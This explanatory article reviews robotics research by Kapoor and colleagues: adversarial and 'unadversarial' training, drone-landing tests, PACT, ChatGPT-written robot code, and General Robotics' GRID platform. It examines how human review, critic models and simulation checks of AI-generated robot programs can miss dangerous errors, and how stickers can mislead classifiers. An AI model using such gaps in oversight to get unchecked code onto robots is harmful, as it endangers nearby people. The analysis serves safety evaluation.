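Here x is an image, y its correct label and δ a change of L2 size at most ε. This is Kapoor's worst-case formula applied to images, where the set W contains every small change to each training image. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the team altered each image in three steps, each in a direction that raised the loss, and then adjusted the weights to classify the altered image correctly. The method does not yield certified robustness, because an attacker who searches harder may find a change that the three steps missed.

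They adapted standard and adversarially trained networks to 12 other image collections in two ways. In fixed-feature transfer, they froze the network and trained only a new final layer. In full-network transfer, they retrained every weight. The table shows accuracy for five of the collections, averaged over ten runs.

| Collection | Fixed-feature, standard | Fixed-feature, robust | Full-network, standard | Full-network, robust |
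|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

With fixed features, the robust networks scored higher on all 12 datasets, by an average of 5.2 percentage points. The two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the combined gain, and the median gain was 2.7 points. With full retraining, the average gain fell to about 0.8 points, and the standard networks scored slightly higher on two datasets.

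The robust networks did this despite being less accurate on ImageNet. A standard ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while one adversarially trained with ε = 3 classified 62.8% correctly. Among equally robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. Accuracy and robustness therefore seem to help transfer separately, although adding robustness usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

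One possible explanation is that adversarial training forces a network to ignore tiny changes that people ignore too, so it learns features more like the ones people use. Salman and colleagues consider the question open. The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but around ten times smaller for most other datasets. They hypothesize that strong adversarial training removes sensitivity to fine detail, which would reduce accuracy only slightly on blurry pictures but a lot when the task is to tell similar aircraft apart. When they shrank all the pictures to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the other datasets behaved like CIFAR, which fits the hypothesis, though they do not consider it conclusive.

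Robust networks were also better starting points for locating and outlining objects in a picture, which is closer to what a drone needs. But in one of these tests, on the PASCAL VOC dataset, the team compared the best of twelve robust networks with a single standard one, so the robust networks had more chances to score well by luck.

Francisco Utrera and colleagues published similar conclusions to those of Salman's team at about the same time, but an earlier study by Ali Shafahi and colleagues had found that standard networks gave better accuracy on the new task. Shafahi's group was trying to preserve resistance to attacks through the transfer, while Salman's team measured only accuracy on ordinary pictures. The Salman result is therefore a reason to expect a drone classifier to be more accurate on ordinary pictures, but not to expect it to resist tampering.

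### Objects designed for a camera

Adversarial training modifies the network, but Kapoor and his co-authors also tried modifying objects so that the network recognises them more reliably. In *Unadversarial Examples* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues looked for the change δ that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as small as possible, whereas an attacker looks for the change that makes it as large as possible.

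An operator can put a sticker on an object but can't edit every pixel that a drone's camera will record. To design a sticker for tigers, the team started with a square of random colours and pasted it onto photographs of tigers at random positions, angles and sizes. After each round, they calculated how every pixel of the sticker affected the loss and adjusted the colours to reduce it, without changing the classifier. For three-dimensional objects, they designed the whole surface texture in a similar way, by rendering the object in random poses against random backgrounds.

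They tested the stickers on ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of damage, including blur, fog, snow and digital noise. A sticker covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy by 31.7 percentage points on average, although neither the classifier nor the sticker was trained on such damage. The stickers also did better than QR codes.

These gains come partly from the test, because every sticker contained a hint of the right answer. The team therefore put the wrong stickers on CIFAR-10 pictures. In the version published in 2021, Salman and colleagues report that the classifier named the actual object 60.3% of the time and the sticker's class 31.2% of the time, compared with 98.9% accuracy when the two matched. So the classifier still uses the rest of the picture, but a sticker on the wrong object would often mislead it, and an operator who relies on stickers therefore has to control who can attach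 them.

The landing test used AirSim to simulate a drone with its camera pointed straight down. A network estimated how far the landing pad was from the centre of each picture, and the drone moved to reduce that distance before taking another, so the test covered the whole perception-action loop. The team trained the network on simulated images and designed a colourful pad for it. In clear air, the drone landed correctly every time on both the new pad and a standard grey one. In fog, according to Microsoft, it succeeded every time on the new pad and 60% of the time on the standard one. In denser fog, it failed on the standard pad but succeeded more than 70% of the time on the new one.

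That is a large improvement, and it did not require slowing the drone down or retraining its network. But a system that misses up to three landings in ten still needs a way to recognise bad conditions and abort. The network was also trained and tested in the same simulator, so the experiment did not test the reality gap.

In a smaller physical test, the team printed stickers on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to four household objects, and photographed each object in 18 poses with and without its sticker. With the stickers, the number of correct classifications out of 18 rose from 4 to 15 for a toy racing car, from 12 to 15 for a toy warplane, from 7 to 10 for a coffee pot and from 4 to 8 for an eggnog container, for a total increase from 27 to 48 out of 72. The stickers clearly helped, and they evidently work when printed and seen in real light. However, four objects are too few to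 predict the gain for a fifth, and the warplane's improvement is a difference of only three photographs.

The method works only if someone controls the object's appearance, so it can't cover every pedestrian, bird or tree. A delivery company can repaint its landing pads, and a factory can mark its parts. Power companies already hang coloured balls on some wires so that pilots notice them, and could choose patterns that suit cameras.

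The designer also needs access to the network, or a close substitute, to calculate how the pattern affects it. That is easy for a company that owns both the drone and the pad, but harder for a road authority whose signs must work for cars from many makers. The team designed its textures with ResNet-50 and tested them in AirSim on ResNet-18, which gives some evidence that patterns carry over between networks. But those two networks have similar architectures, and competing carmakers' systems may differ much more.

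## Robots run by large pretrained models, and who checks them

Each network in those experiments did one job, such as labelling a picture or finding a landing pad. From 2022, Kapoor and his colleagues worked on foundation models that a robot could use for many jobs. Such a model can go wrong in more ways than a landing-pad detector. In the later papers, a person, a simulator or another model checks what the foundation model proposes, and the papers contain no proofs.

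### PACT: predicting a robot's next move

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. In *PACT*, Bonatti, Vemprala and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to a robot's history, a long sequence of alternating states and actions. A state here is a sensor reading, such as a laser scan, not the robot's true position. The perception-action causal transformer (PACT) works in four steps.

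1. An encoder turns every sensor reading and every action into a token, a list of 128 numbers.
2. A transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, processes the tokens from the last 16 time steps. "Causal" means that each prediction uses only earlier tokens.
3. One output predicts the next action from the current state, so it can steer the robot.
4. Another output predicts the next state's token from the current state and action, so it serves as a model of how the robot moves.

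The team tried this on MuSHR, a small car with a laser scanner, and on a simulated agent with a colour camera. The car's training data came from 5,500 simulated drives by an expert planning program around a map of a real office. The team then froze PACT and added small networks for other tasks, including localisation (estimating how far the car has moved from its starting point).

With 100 training drives for these tasks, PACT's average localisation error was 10.3 metres, against 18.5 metres for a network that learned all the tasks from scratch. With all 5,500 drives, the errors were 3.84 and 4.87 metres. But a network trained from scratch for localisation alone had an error of 3.08 metres with the full data, lower than PACT's 3.62 metres even after the team retrained the whole model. Pretraining therefore helps most when data for the new task is scarce.

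Learning to predict actions mattered more for the car than learning to predict states, while the camera agent needed both. The car's localisation error was 52 metres with a version that predicted only states, 4.34 metres with one that predicted only actions, and 4.21 metres with the full model.

Larger networks predicted the expert's actions more accurately on recorded data but crashed the simulated car sooner. Bonatti and colleagues attribute the earlier crashes to longer computing time, which was 23 milliseconds per decision for the largest network and 16 for the smallest. That explanation is plausible, but the difference is less than a tenth of the 77 milliseconds between laser scans, so something else may have contributed.

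The team also put the simulator-trained model in a real car, whose longest runs were about 80 metres. Some of the model's skill evidently carried over from the simulator, but these were its best runs, and the team gave no average distance or crash rate.

PACT has no separate safety specification. It imitates a planner that avoided obstacles, and nobody can inspect its reasoning before the car moves. Even its forecast of the next state is a list of 128 numbers, from which an engineer can't tell whether the car will clear a wall.

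### ChatGPT as a robot programmer

In *ChatGPT for Robotics*, Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues (2023), including Kapoor, had ChatGPT write programs for robots instead of steering them directly. Unlike a list of numbers, a program is readable by a person. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Engineers write a library of robot functions with descriptive names, such as `get_position` and `fly_to`.
2. A prompt lists the functions and describes the task, the surroundings and any constraints.
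3. ChatGPT writes code. A person reads it or runs it in a simulator, then tells ChatGPT in ordinary language what to fix.
4. When the person is satisfied, the code goes onto the robot.

Engineers can add some safety by building obstacle avoidance into a library function such as `move_to`. ChatGPT then sets the destination, and conventional software plans a safe path. This protection is lost when ChatGPT's task is to write the obstacle avoidance code itself.

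The researchers set that task for a simulated drone in AirSim. The drone had to approach a goal in small steps, and move only if its distance sensor showed at least 10 metres of free space ahead. Otherwise it had to turn until it found a clear direction. ChatGPT wrote a program with most of the right parts, but the reviewer noticed two faults. The drone did not turn back towards the goal after each step, and the program did not use the drone's current heading when it calculated the next one. The reviewer described each fault in a sentence or two, and ChatGPT rewrote the relevant lines.

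The last version of the program printed in the paper still contains a dangerous error. The drone reports its heading in degrees, but the program passes that number to cosine and sine functions that expect radians. Suppose the drone has turned to 30°. The program treats this as 30 radians, which is about 4.77 full turns, or the same direction as −81°. The sensor detects no obstacle at 30°, and the drone then flies five metres in a direction 111° away, which it has not checked.

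The mistake was there from the start, in the calculation that the reviewer's second correction changed. The paper includes only excerpts of the conversation, so a later correction may have fixed it. In another task, a wind turbine inspection, ChatGPT converted degrees to radians correctly, so a reviewer could not infer from one correct program that the next would be correct.

Running the program in a simulator would expose the error more easily than reading the code, but only if the reviewer thinks to test headings other than 0°. Zero degrees equals zero radians, so a drone whose goal lies straight ahead at that heading would fly correctly despite the error.

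This makes the choice of reviewer important. Vemprala and colleagues wanted to replace the specialist engineer with a "potentially non-technical" user who supervises the robot in ordinary language. Such a user can see a simulated drone fly the wrong way, but probably can't spot a missing unit conversion. This supervision works for faults that show up in the simulation, but not for those that appear only under conditions nobody tried.

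The original version of the paper reports demonstrations but no success rates, so it shows that the method can work but not how often. ChatGPT controlled a real drone that drew its user's attention to a drink and inspected an orchid, and it programmed a real robot arm to build the Microsoft logo from wooden blocks. In simulation, it inspected a turbine and searched rooms for objects.

Vemprala and colleagues warned against giving language models full control of a robot, especially in safety-critical applications, because the models will eventually produce wrong answers. They considered a human supervisor necessary and called the method "a tool to augment human capacity".

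Their advice assumes that the supervisor catches the errors that matter, but they did not measure this. As a hypothetical example, if 2% of generated programs contain a dangerous error and reviewers catch 90% of those, a company that deploys 1,000 programs a year will put two dangerous ones on its robots. If reviewers catch only half, the number rises to ten. Researchers could test this directly by planting known errors in robot programs and counting how many of them reviewers find by reading, by simulation and by both. Better models make fewer dangerous errors, but reviewers may also catch a smaller share of them, because people find it hard to keep looking for errors that seldom appear.

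### GRID: one model directs the others

Later in 2023, Kapoor's new company had software do more of the checking. Its platform, GRID, uses a language model to coordinate specialist models for tasks such as detecting objects and estimating depth. In one demonstration, Vemprala and colleagues gave GRID an aerial image and asked for a safe place to land, with no further input. The language model, GPT-4, first called a model that answers questions about pictures, which identified grassy areas. It then called a second model to outline the grass and a third to estimate depth, and chose a patch that was grassy and flat.

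Combining models lets each do what it is good at, but their errors can also combine. The first two steps might mistake a pond covered in green algae for grass, and the pond would also pass the depth check because it is flat. If three models were each right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 86% of the time.

In GRID, one language model, the *actor*, proposes a plan and another, the *critic*, suggests changes, and they repeat this until the plan is settled. The actor then writes code, and the platform checks it and returns any errors. AirGen, a simulator that the company built on AirSim, runs the program and reports whether the robot did what it should. User feedback is optional at every stage, whereas the ChatGPT paper had required human review before deployment.

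Vemprala and colleagues found that the actor-critic arrangement reduced errors, though they gave no figures. It should help with occasional mistakes, but it helps less with errors that both models tend to make, such as getting the direction of a coordinate axis wrong. Two models trained on similar data will share some errors of this kind.

The simulator is a more independent check, because a simulated crash does not depend on either model's assessment. The GRID paper proposes three uses for this *simulation feedback*. The language model can rewrite its code after each failure, and engineers can train the language model on the results or retrain an individual specialist model, for example to recognise distant objects from the air.

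Repeated attempts make a pass less convincing, however. Suppose a flawed program has a 10% chance of passing a simulated test by luck. If the software tries 20 such programs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Engineers can guard against this by retesting the successful program in conditions not used to develop it, but this doesn't remove the simulator's own errors.

All the experiments in the GRID paper took place in AirGen. A simulated drone landed on an oil rig in snow, fog and poor light, and in another demonstration the models picked out thin wires in an ordinary colour image. The paper gives no success rate for either task.

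### What a licence can enforce

The GRID paper has a short section on safety, limited to "bugs or incompleteness in AI engineering". It notes that a robot sees only part of its surroundings and that a neural network's behaviour is hard to characterise. Training on more data might reduce overconfident errors in unfamiliar conditions, but Vemprala and colleagues call this an important open problem. They list existing methods that GRID users could try, including formal proofs, and recommend testing in simulation before deployment.

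They also rely on Responsible AI Licenses, because algorithms do not yet solve the problem. These licences let people use and share software on condition that they avoid certain harmful uses. This remedy does not fit the problem the section sets out, because a licence addresses deliberate misuse and a bug can harm people even when the user obeys every term.

If someone misuses the software, the licence gives its owner grounds to withdraw permission or sue. That can influence an established company, which is easy to identify and has assets and lawyers, but it does little about an anonymous builder who downloads the software and runs it offline, the kind of person Kapoor worried about in 2019. The owner also can't act until they discover the misuse, often after the harm has happened.

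A licence could do more to prevent accidental harm if it required specific precautions, such as a tested emergency stop or a named person who approves each deployment. Hosting the models on its own servers gives a company more control than a licence does, because the company can log what customers do and cut off access, which it cannot do with a copy on someone else's computer. GRID has since moved toward hosting, though for reasons of computing power.

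### A humanoid without an emergency stop

General Robotics described the newer design in *Agentic Architectures for Robotics* (2025). Most of the specialist models run on remote servers, and the platform gives robots of the same type the same commands. Separate software agents, each a language model with an assigned role, plan the task, write the code and criticise the result. The planner must cite the documentation behind each action, and the platform keeps records that link the user's request to the plan, the code and the robot's actions. These records would help an investigator trace a failure to its cause, and perhaps to the person responsible.

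The company tested GRID on real robots, including two arms, a drone, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Again, the results are mostly individual demonstrations. In one, the humanoid had to pick up a bag of crisps and hand it to the nearest person. Staff approved each step because this model of robot "does not have an effective emergency stop mechanism".

That was a sensible precaution and the clearest example of human approval in the company's published work. The reason given suggests that the staff might not have required approval for every step if they had had a good emergency stop. But approval prevents a bad action that the reviewer recognises in advance, while a stop button limits the damage after somebody notices it, and there is little time to notice when a robot is handing something to a person.

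How much a person can review in advance depends on GRID's mode. In one mode, it writes a complete program, which an engineer can read and simulate before the robot moves. In the other, the language model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. When the company asked a robot arm to clear a table, GRID picked up one object at a time and retried after failures. Working step by step makes the robot more adaptable but leaves no finished program to approve, so a reviewer must either watch each step or set limits beforehand.

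Nobody can approve every movement a robot makes either. When the four-legged robot searched for a warning sign, GRID repeatedly estimated depth from the camera image and chose a new direction. The depth model alone could run about five times a second in the company's tests. A person can approve the search program, its speed limit and the area it may enter, but the robot then has to sense and move unsupervised.

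The company also had GRID create a navigation skill for a wheeled robot, revising the code until the simulated robot went 60 seconds without a collision. That is a reasonable target for a prototype but weak evidence of safety. If collisions happen at random at a constant rate, a robot that averages one every 20 seconds still has a 5% chance of going a minute without one (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), and the repeated revisions gave it more than one chance to pass.

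In another test, the company gave GRID the American rules for commercial drones and asked it to approve flight plans. It rejected some routes through restricted airspace and flagged flights that were too high. For one plan near several airports, it replied that the route was "likely" in controlled airspace and required authorisation. The warning is useful, but the rule it cited depends on the class of airspace, which can be looked up exactly. A fixed check against an airspace map would be a better final safeguard than a language model's reading of the rules.

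### From Scaled Foundations to General Robotics

The company, which became General Robotics in 2025, has grown from five employees in 2023 to about 50, according to GeekWire, and has raised nearly $34 million. Construct Capital led the latest round in April 2026, joined by Khosla Ventures, Accenture Ventures, Nvidia and Valo Ventures. Kapoor told GeekWire that the company had about a dozen customers in manufacturing, logistics, energy and defence, and revenue in the millions of dollars. One customer is HTX, the science and technology agency of Singapore's home affairs ministry.

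In September 2026 the company launched Auto Engineering, a set of agents that assemble, test and debug robot deployments. General Robotics (2026) claims that connecting a new robot now takes as little as two hours instead of a month, adding an AI model as little as 20 minutes instead of three days, and transferring a skill to a different type of robot as little as an hour and a half instead of three days. It also claims that creating and deploying a new skill takes as little as two days.

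These are the company's best cases, and Jungco (2026) notes in *NVIDIA-Backed GRID* that nobody has independently benchmarked them. The company also says that AI wrote 80% of GRID's code and that GRID cuts the time to connect a robot by 99.7% (Koetsier, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed Robot Platform Says AI Wrote 80% Of Its Code*). The 99.7% appears to count nights and weekends, since two hours is 0.3% of the 720 hours in a month. Against about 168 working hours, the saving is still 98.8%. None of these figures measures how often the resulting robots fail.

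### What a person must still approve

The public description differs markedly from the 2023 advice. Neither the launch announcement nor Kapoor's GeekWire interview mentions a step that requires a person's approval. The company or its customers may still require approval, and a factory may have its own fences, emergency stops and safety inspections.

| Step | ChatGPT for Robotics, 2023 | GRID, September 2026 |
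|---|---|---|
| Create the program or skill | ChatGPT | GRID |
| Test it | A person reads the code or runs a simulation | GRID builds and runs simulations |
| Approve it for a real robot | A person | Not stated |
| Decide what to fix | A person describes the fault | GRID monitors failures and chooses changes |

Kapoor said that the new system can "magnify and accelerate each engineer's capability", so engineers are evidently still involved, much as in the 2023 description of a tool that augments people. But an engineer who handles more robots has less time to check each one. Koetsier reports the company's claim that after a robot's first new task, later skills can deploy in 10 to 15 minutes. At that speed GRID could produce four to six skills an hour, while a reviewer who spends half an hour on each could approve two. The customer would have to hire more reviewers, accept a slower pace or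 let some skills through without a full review.

Letting some changes through without human review can be reasonable if the company decides in advance which ones need it. A new way of sorting cans inside a locked cage needs less attention than a higher speed limit near workers. Shared skills need the most attention, because the 2025 design lets General Robotics send a new skill to a whole fleet in a single update, and a mistake in the skill would reach every robot that uses it.
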